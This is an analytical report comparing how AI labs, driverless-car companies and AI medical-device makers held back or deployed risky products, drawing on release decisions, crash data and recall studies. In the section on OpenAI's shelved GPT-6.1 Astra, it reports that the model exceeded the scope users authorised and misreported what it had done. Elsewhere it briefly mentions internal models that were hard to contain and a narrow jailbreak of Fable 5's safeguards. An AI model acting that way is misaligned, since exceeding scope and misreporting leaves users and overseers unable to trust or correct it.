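Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022. Amodei decided not to release it and continued safety tests. ChatGPT appeared about three months later. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

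Amodei held Claude back more because of other developers than because of Claude itself. In Tan's model, a company that distrusts its rivals hurries to launch before they do. Amodei also worried about what rivals would do, but he decided to wait because he thought launching would make them hurry. Which response makes sense depends on whether rivals are already racing. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after its rivals had started racing.

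Amodei has since said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, as NDTV reported. The gain could hardly have exceeded the three months or so between his decision and ChatGPT's launch. Even a three-month gain assumes that a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, and Blenderbot, which came out that August, did not. Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but nobody knows whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

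Perrigo reports that the delay gained Anthropic credibility with many people working on AI safety, who saw it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money. They trusted Amodei's warnings more than similar ones from Altman. In July 2023 Amodei testified to US senators about catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore lose customers by waiting and still gain influence with people who work on policy. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was "not totally clear-cut".

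The case also shows how hard it is to measure expertise, since Claude's delay could count as restraint by a beginner or by an expert, depending on the indicator used. Anthropic had been in business for only a short time, but Amodei had been vice president for research at OpenAI, where he helped to discover scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. Several senior OpenAI staff had left with him.

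### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it was not going to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* calls this an unusual step. The model was exceptionally good at hacking. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic as writing that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

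Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. An attacker with the model could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

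When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI took about three weeks. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts. Mythos had completed it in three of ten, and no earlier model had completed it at all. With so few attempts, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos could easily be due to chance.

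OpenAI favoured broader access. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Mythos announcement, it said it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. They would get versions of existing models that refused fewer security requests, and those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for defensive work. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred to rely on identity checks and published criteria.

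OpenAI was stricter with its closest equivalent to Mythos. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The public could use GPT-5.5 only with strong safeguards. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's model in weeks, but this did not undo Anthropic's caution, because both companies kept the least restricted versions from the public. OpenAI had started its access programme in February, before Glasswing, so it was not simply copying Anthropic.

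The partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, though Anthropic said that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations. It also said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had yet built.

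Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but with safeguards that passed some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Work on the safeguards must have begun more than a week earlier, because the US and British governments, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to break them. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, but Anthropic warned that somebody probably would in time.

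Anthropic's standard seems to have moved between April and June. It first treated Mythos as too capable for any existing safeguards. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) later said that safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". GovAI warned about this kind of comparison, in which one company's release makes the next look acceptable. GPT-5.5 may have made it easier for Anthropic to justify releasing Fable 5, although the new safeguards were a better reason to release it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models.

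On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same minor flaws. It also objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

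The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows how access has changed since April. Security teams and life scientists can now apply to use the latest Mythos model, and the public can use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. Anthropic began by choosing about 50 partners, but it now runs verification programmes similar to those OpenAI was running in April.

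### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model could do more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

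*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of how it reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because if a model exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions, a user who relies on its report won't notice.

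This is the clearest case of restraint by a frontier developer, because OpenAI had a working model and had set a launch month, and its head of safety gave specific reasons at the time. Much of the evidence about LaMDA comes from people recalling the decision later.

Comparing a model with its predecessor instead of with competitors' models also prevents a rival's careless release from lowering the standard. But the developer still accepts the predecessor's faults, much as NASA accepted seal damage on earlier flights before the *Challenger* disaster.

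OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a new model. OpenAI's restraint has not risen steadily with its experience. It held back GPT-2 when the company was small, released ChatGPT in 2022 while Google waited, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra once it was one of the largest AI companies. By then it also had a reputation to protect, as Google did in 2022.

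### How long the delays lasted

Rivals' products seem to have limited how long developers held models back:

| Model held back | Rival's product | Developer's own release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bard, to testers, February 2023 | About 10 weeks |
| First Claude | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | Less than 5 months |
| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, tested by 30 April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | About 6 weeks |

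Amodei says Anthropic released the first Claude because the race had already begun. The timing of LaMDA's release strongly suggests the same reason, but the case is weaker for Mythos because Anthropic was already working on a public version. The pattern resembles the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which the best predictor of a risky move was the opponent's last move. But these are famous cases, and a company can cancel a model without telling anyone. Outsiders would have the most difficulty finding delays that lasted for years or never ended.

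The same companies are also among the largest deployers of AI. Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 50 partners in April and had a model of the same class in very wide use by June. OpenAI cancelled one version of a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. Holding models back affected when they were released, with what safeguards and to whom first, but did little to limit how widely the companies eventually deployed AI. A ranking of these developers by caution would also be different in 2022 than in 2026.

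### Models the public never sees

Companies can still use a model that they hold back from the public. While Google withheld LaMDA, it used technology from the project in its search engine, and its employees talked to the chatbot. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, so officials also treated access inside the company as a risk. Anthropic's 14-day trial rule addresses only part of that risk.

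On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and some of these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

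This is some of the best evidence that knowing a system well makes people cautious, because these employees had seen models that outsiders had not. But we know only that "many" were worried, not how many, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. These employees also do not decide what to release. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, though it has dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

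Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A model that is hard to control could do damage inside the company, where it may have access to valuable code and research. Outsiders also learn less about an internal model, because users cannot report its failures and the developer may publish nothing about it. Mythos Preview was an exception, since Anthropic published the system card and gave outside partners access. A developer that keeps its strongest model entirely to itself may look restrained while taking risks that outsiders cannot judge.

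### Scarce computing power or good publicity

One sceptical explanation for these delays is that large models are expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might ration one and call this safety. Anthropic's prices offer some support for this. In April it charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. The drop would make sense if the first version was expensive to run, but companies also set prices by what customers will pay.

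A shortage of computing power explains the choice of partners less well. A company with too little of it would do better to sell access to the highest bidder than to give away up to $100 million worth. If Anthropic was short of computing power in April, it must also have found much more within nine weeks to offer Fable 5 to the public. That is possible, so a shortage may have played some part. However, Fable's safeguards diverted requests by subject, such as hacking or biology, while a company that only wanted to save computing power would have diverted the longest requests.

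The other explanation is publicity, since a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's capability. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the view that every warning is marketing timed to raise the company's valuation, but does not endorse it, because nobody can prove what people intended. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark did tell Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was to show that "a safer technology makes more money".

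CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included language model releases among its case studies of costly signals, which are actions that would be too damaging for a company to take if it didn't mean them. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote the study. She and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying a release and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, which displeased Altman, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

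Of these signals, delaying Claude in 2022 probably required the largest sacrifice. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in a new market and could not know that it would gain credibility in return. It gave up less by restricting Mythos, since it had dozens of prominent partners and a public version on sale within nine weeks. But its claim that Mythos was dangerous had outside support from a UK AI Security Institute test, in which the model did what no earlier model had done. Publicity is an even weaker explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had to tell customers that its newest model had performed worse in safety tests than the one they were already using.

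## Fleet and crash records of driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a broader test than individual release decisions, because companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and some also publish how far their cars drive. These records seriously weaken the claim that experts deploy least. Waymo has worked on driverless cars longer than any of its main rivals, and it runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

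California's permit records cover every company that tests driverless cars there, so they avoid the problem of comparing only famous pairs of companies. A paper from the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a human driver, down from a peak of 58, and six that could test without one. Only Waymo had a permit to run a driverless service. The most experienced company had therefore deployed most, and nearly all the others hadn't deployed at all. Many of them may have had nothing ready to release, so the permits don't show that they were cautious.

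### Five driverless programmes

| Programme | Start | First public rides without a human driver | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Alphabet) | 2009 | 2020 | 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 | Operating, but not on freeways |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 2013 | 2022 | About 5 million driverless miles by late 2023 | Closed its taxi business after December 2024 |
| Zoox (Amazon) | 2014 | 2025 | Began with free rides in Las Vegas | Operating |
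| Uber | 2015 | None | Test cars with human operators | Fatal crash in 2018, sold in 2020 |
| Tesla | 2015 (Autopilot goes on sale) | 2026 | About 1,000 Cybercabs, by NHTSA's estimate | Operating, under federal audit |

The four companies that brought driverless cars to the public each took about nine to eleven years to do so. The start dates are approximate, and Tesla spent much of that time selling driver assistance, but the newcomers did not obviously skip the years of work that Waymo put in. The companies differed more in how much evidence of safety they could show.

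Waymo itself had little driverless experience when it opened its Phoenix service in 2020. The data it published then covered 6.1 million miles of testing with trained drivers in the cars, but only 65,000 miles without them. Human drivers in Phoenix would have, on average, about one-eighth of an injury crash over 65,000 miles, so Waymo had to rely on supervised tests and simulation. It gained nearly all its driverless experience by deploying.

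### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. The company says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Waymo calculates these figures as follows:

1. It counts its driverless cars' crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, whoever was at fault. A crash counts as serious if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury.
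2. It takes police records of human crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways, and divides the number of passenger vehicles that crashed by the miles people drove.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes.
4. It gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

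The table compares Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
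| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% fewer |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't separate crashes where a Waymo hit the car in front from those where another driver hit a Waymo from behind, and careful driving can do little to prevent the second kind.

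The main result holds up under rough checks. If Waymo dropped its adjustment for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The figure for serious crashes rests on only three events, where human drivers would have had 58, but chance alone could not explain the gap. The true reduction is probably between about 85% and 99%.

Other limits are harder to correct. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is an easier standard than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo cites its own research with the insurer Swiss Re that still found about 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for recent human-driven models. The method also ignores the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo cannot yet make a separate claim about deaths, because at the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, only about three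 would be expected over its mileage.

Waymo's employees did this work, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes its crash list and mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and Waymo has since applied it to almost five times as many miles.

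Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, raised a different objection with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from several years ago may reveal little about the cars on the road today. Waymo pools data from all its versions because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare. Recent versions account for most of the miles because Waymo's mileage has grown so fast, but a new fault could still take months to show up in the pooled data.

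Waymo has good evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. If people had driven the same miles, they would have had about 841 more injury crashes. Waymo says it spared at least 841 people an injury, which assumes that each of its journeys replaced one of the same length by a human driver. Even if the true number is half that, keeping the cars off the road would have left hundreds more people injured. The formal models allow for this, since in them a developer with better judgement deploys more when its product is good.

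### What Tesla's crash reports can show

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee aboard to supervise. It reported 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, and Electrek found that a safety monitor was present in all of them. Tesla at first asked NHTSA to withhold the crash descriptions as confidential business information, so the public could not tell whether a Tesla had hit something or another driver had hit a stationary Tesla. Tesla later refiled the reports with the descriptions included.

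The crashes were milder than critics might have expected. EVwire put the average speed at 5.9 mph, and in several cases a car, bus or scooter had hit a stationary Tesla. But in at least two crashes a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator took over a car that had signalled for help, sped up and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. The redactions had hidden both some harmless collisions and a weakness in Tesla's backup system.

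Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's taxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles. It reported that human drivers were four times safer by Tesla's own measure. That comparison is partly unfair to Tesla, because driverless car companies must report even slight contact, while people often don't report a scraped bumper. But Tesla's safety monitors may also have prevented crashes that a driverless car would have had, which would make its record look better. Tesla's crash rate isn't comparable to Waymo's one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, since most of Tesla's crashes injured nobody.

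Counting only injury crashes would make the comparison fairer but leave too little data. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or 2.6 over 800,000 miles. A fleet as safe as those drivers could easily have anywhere from zero to five over that distance. Serious crashes are even rarer, so Tesla would need to drive about 18 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than Austin's human drivers.

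Federal reports cannot fill the gap because NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage or the number of vehicles they run, as two senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. The senators also criticised Tesla's promotion of its driver assistance, which compared Tesla crashes in which an airbag opened with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader group. Waymo uses airbag crashes for both sides of its comparison. The senators were campaigning for stricter rules, but anyone can check that difference in method.

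### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a car with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla declared that the Cybercab met every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to find out whether Tesla had decided on its own that some of the standards did not apply.

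A week later NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 detailed requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The final deadline was 30 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*). Tesla replied, but the version it made public contained no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

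Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead, but that would have limited production, and Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reports that Tesla also plans to start selling the car to the public by the end of 2026, with the audit still open.

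Zoox had already tried certifying a car without a steering wheel. NHTSA investigated, then closed the case in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstration rides, and Zoox agreed to withdraw its statements that the car met the standards. Tesla still chose to certify its own car a year later. Zoox, a newcomer much smaller than Waymo, had also shown some restraint in spring 2025, when it suspended its driverless cars after a crash in Las Vegas that hurt nobody.

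Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. Most were minor, though one at 5 mph sent somebody to hospital. Injuries from another, at 53 mph in Florida, are listed as unknown. Without mileage figures, we can't tell whether eight crashes is a good or bad record.

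Loynds adds that every time a remote operator took over in these reports, a collision followed. But the reports cover only crashes, so they would omit any takeovers that ended safely, however many there were.

NHTSA is also considering a petition about speeding near schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the petitioner supplied three links to videos of Tesla's taxis and that the complaints involve no crashes or injuries. Three videos cannot show how often the cars speed, but Tesla could work this out from its speed data.

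The audit shows that Tesla put a new kind of car into service before regulators had accepted its reasoning. Because the audit is about whether Tesla's certification was lawful, it isn't evidence that the Cybercab is dangerous. Tesla has more than a decade of experience with supervised driving, but it is new to driverless operation and has published far less evidence than Waymo.

### Uber's fatal crash

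Uber provides better evidence that a newcomer took larger risks. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined how the car's software and the company's decisions contributed to the crash.

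The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, a built-in delay postponed braking for another second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms were making the cars brake. It had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car.

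The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one in autumn 2017. Around the same time, Google publicly showed videos of drivers who stopped watching the road during its 2013 AutoPilot trial. Uber also filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention first, and then Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight. Inexperience with driverless cars explains some of the software's design, but not the decision to remove the second operator. Uber also had experts, having hired dozens of people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre in 2015.

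Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and sold its driverless car programme to a smaller company, Aurora, in 2020. Uber's way of testing did not become the industry standard.

### Cruise's pedestrian crash

Cruise is a harder case, because it was ten years old and its cars had driven millions of miles without anyone at the wheel. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise, but not Waymo, to halve its fleet.

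On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software then wrongly treated the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A careful driver might also have hit the pedestrian, but few would have kept driving. Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but did not mention it. They relied on a video to show it, which a poor internet connection may have interrupted. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information.

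Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

None of this shows that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, or about two in 5 million miles. After its first million driverless miles, Cruise had reported fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers had. But a million miles could reveal little about rare and serious failures, such as a car moving off with somebody underneath it.

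Waymo is the oldest and largest operator partly because two big rivals, Uber and Cruise, ended their driverless-car programmes, and partly because Alphabet could afford more than a decade of losses. Comparing only the programmes still running in 2026 makes experience look more closely linked to success than it was, because it leaves out these two companies, which took large risks and failed.

### Waymo's failures around school buses

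Waymo has not always been careful either, despite its experience. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus with its stop arm out and red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between August and November. In one, a child had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

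Waymo told the school district about a software update, but the district recorded at least five more illegal passes after that. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children until the company had fixed the problem, but Waymo refused. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

Waymo's refusal is evidence about its restraint, because it would have lost a small part of its business in one city by stopping for a few hours on school days, and it already knew that its first fix had failed. These incidents injured nobody, and human drivers pass school buses illegally too.

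The headline safety figures could not have revealed the problem because they count crashes, not cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone. In their letter, the two senators asked NHTSA to collect reports of other dangerous incidents, including those involving school buses and blocked emergency vehicles.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. When it began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there, it could not offer the kind of evidence it has for city streets.

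On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. California's DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to correct the fault. It began restoring freeway rides in late July, as Holt (2026) describes in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

On 5 November, despite the correction, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to KQED's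 *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

Waymo replied, correctly, that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. This is only partly reassuring, since people working on a closed road don't expect traffic. The incidents involved four cars in a week and made up a tiny fraction of Waymo's journeys. The DMV objected less to their number than to the same failure returning after a restriction, a recall and a software change.

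The ban leaves most of Waymo's business unaffected. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and it still carries passengers on city streets. California will lift the order when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo again suspended driverless freeway rides in every other market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though no regulator there had ordered it to. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo showed more restraint than it had over school buses, but it acted only after its cars had again driven into the kind of closure that June's recall was meant to keep them out of.

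## Device recalls, hospital checks and laboratory safety grades

Only a handful of companies run driverless taxis, so one company's decision can change the overall pattern. Medicine provides much larger samples. The FDA has cleared more than a thousand AI devices, and over two thousand US hospitals have answered questions about how they test the AI they use. The main studies cover every device on the FDA's list or every hospital that replied, which makes it harder to pick only cases that support a conclusion. There are too few frontier developers for similar statistics, but a panel of experts has graded nine of them on the same criteria.

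### When AI devices fail

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. US rules also count repairs and software corrections as recalls, so makers don't always take back a recalled device. Some devices had several recalls, and some recalls covered several devices. Counting each pairing of a device and a recall as one event gave a total of 182.

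Of these 182 events, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements, 44 involved slow or lost functions, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have had little to do with AI. More than half of the events were still open when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That figure may exaggerate how early recalls tend to come, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late one. A second calculation by Lee and colleagues, which allows for the devices' different ages, implies that 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years, and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The risk was therefore still highest just after launch. In this respect, some makers resembled the firm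 with weak tests in Choi and colleagues' model, which launched at once and let its customers find the problems.

### Public companies and their recalls

Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but had nearly all the recall events. The table shows numbers calculated from the percentages that Lee and colleagues published.

| | Public companies | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
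| AI devices | 505 | 445 |
| Recall events | 167 | 15 |
| Recall events per 100 devices | 33 | 3 |
| Units affected per event | About 10,500 | About 1,500 |

The tenfold difference in events exaggerates the contrast, because a single fault in software shared by ten devices counts ten times. Comparing devices with any recall to devices with none avoids this problem. On that measure, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a public company's device, after adjusting for clinical validation, year of clearance and medical specialty.

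If experience made companies more careful, established companies should have tested their devices more thoroughly than newcomers. Among the recalled devices, the share with no reported clinical validation was 77.7% for established public companies, 96.9% for smaller public companies and 40% for private companies. Among public companies, the established ones reported validation more often, which fits the claim. The figure for private companies fits less well, because they reported validation most often and there is no reason to think they were the most experienced. The categories record size and ownership, so they don't distinguish old private companies from new ones.

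These shares also cover only recalled devices. If 75% of all devices from established public companies lacked validation, a share of 77.7% among their recalled devices would be unremarkable. To compare how carefully the three kinds of company work, researchers would need the same figures for the 890 devices without a recall.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster. Wider use could produce the same pattern. A fault that affects one scan in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 scans and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. Public companies' recalls affected about seven times as many units each, which suggests that their products were more widely used. The adjusted figure of 5.9 does not account for how widely a product was used. A large company may also have more staff to investigate complaints. A recall happens only if somebody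 finds a fault and acts on it, so a maker with no recalls may be either careful or inattentive.

### Clinical studies before sale

Running a trial before selling a device is one of the clearest signs of restraint in medicine. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether devices with such trials had fewer recalls. It followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

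| Devices | Number | Share with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The gap in recall rates between devices with and without a clinical study is too large to be chance, but the study may not be what prevented the recalls. Hardware made a bigger difference, since scanners and implants can fail in ways that software cannot. Ren and colleagues' statistical model accounted for hardware, medical specialty, safety reports and other factors. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, it estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The plausible ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, overlap almost completely. The method is designed to shrink weak associations,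 which may partly explain why the gap is no longer threefold.

Public companies' higher recall rate may also come from hardware, if companies that make scanners are more often public than companies that make only software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, and Ren and colleagues had no measure of a maker's size, ownership or experience.

A clinical study is only weak evidence that a device's maker was careful. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, examined the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study. Only four of those studies gave details of their design, and only one reported results separately for men and women. The FDA's list has since grown to 1,357 devices, and hardly any makers have tested whether their devices improve patients' health, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually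 tested on patient outcomes*. Both experienced and inexperienced makers can therefore sell a device with little evidence behind it.

### Hospitals that check what they use

When a developer provides little evidence that a model works, a hospital can make up for this by testing the model on its own patients. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, Nong and colleagues found that about 65% used predictive models (McDill 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of the hospitals that used them, 92% did so to predict how inpatients' health would develop, 79% to identify high-risk outpatients and 51% to help with scheduling. Only 61% had tested their models for accuracy, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others.

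Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both kinds of test, so the hospitals with the most technical skill used AI and also checked it. Rural hospitals and others with fewer resources tend to buy finished products. They most needed to check these models, which developers may have designed for very different patients, but were the least able to.

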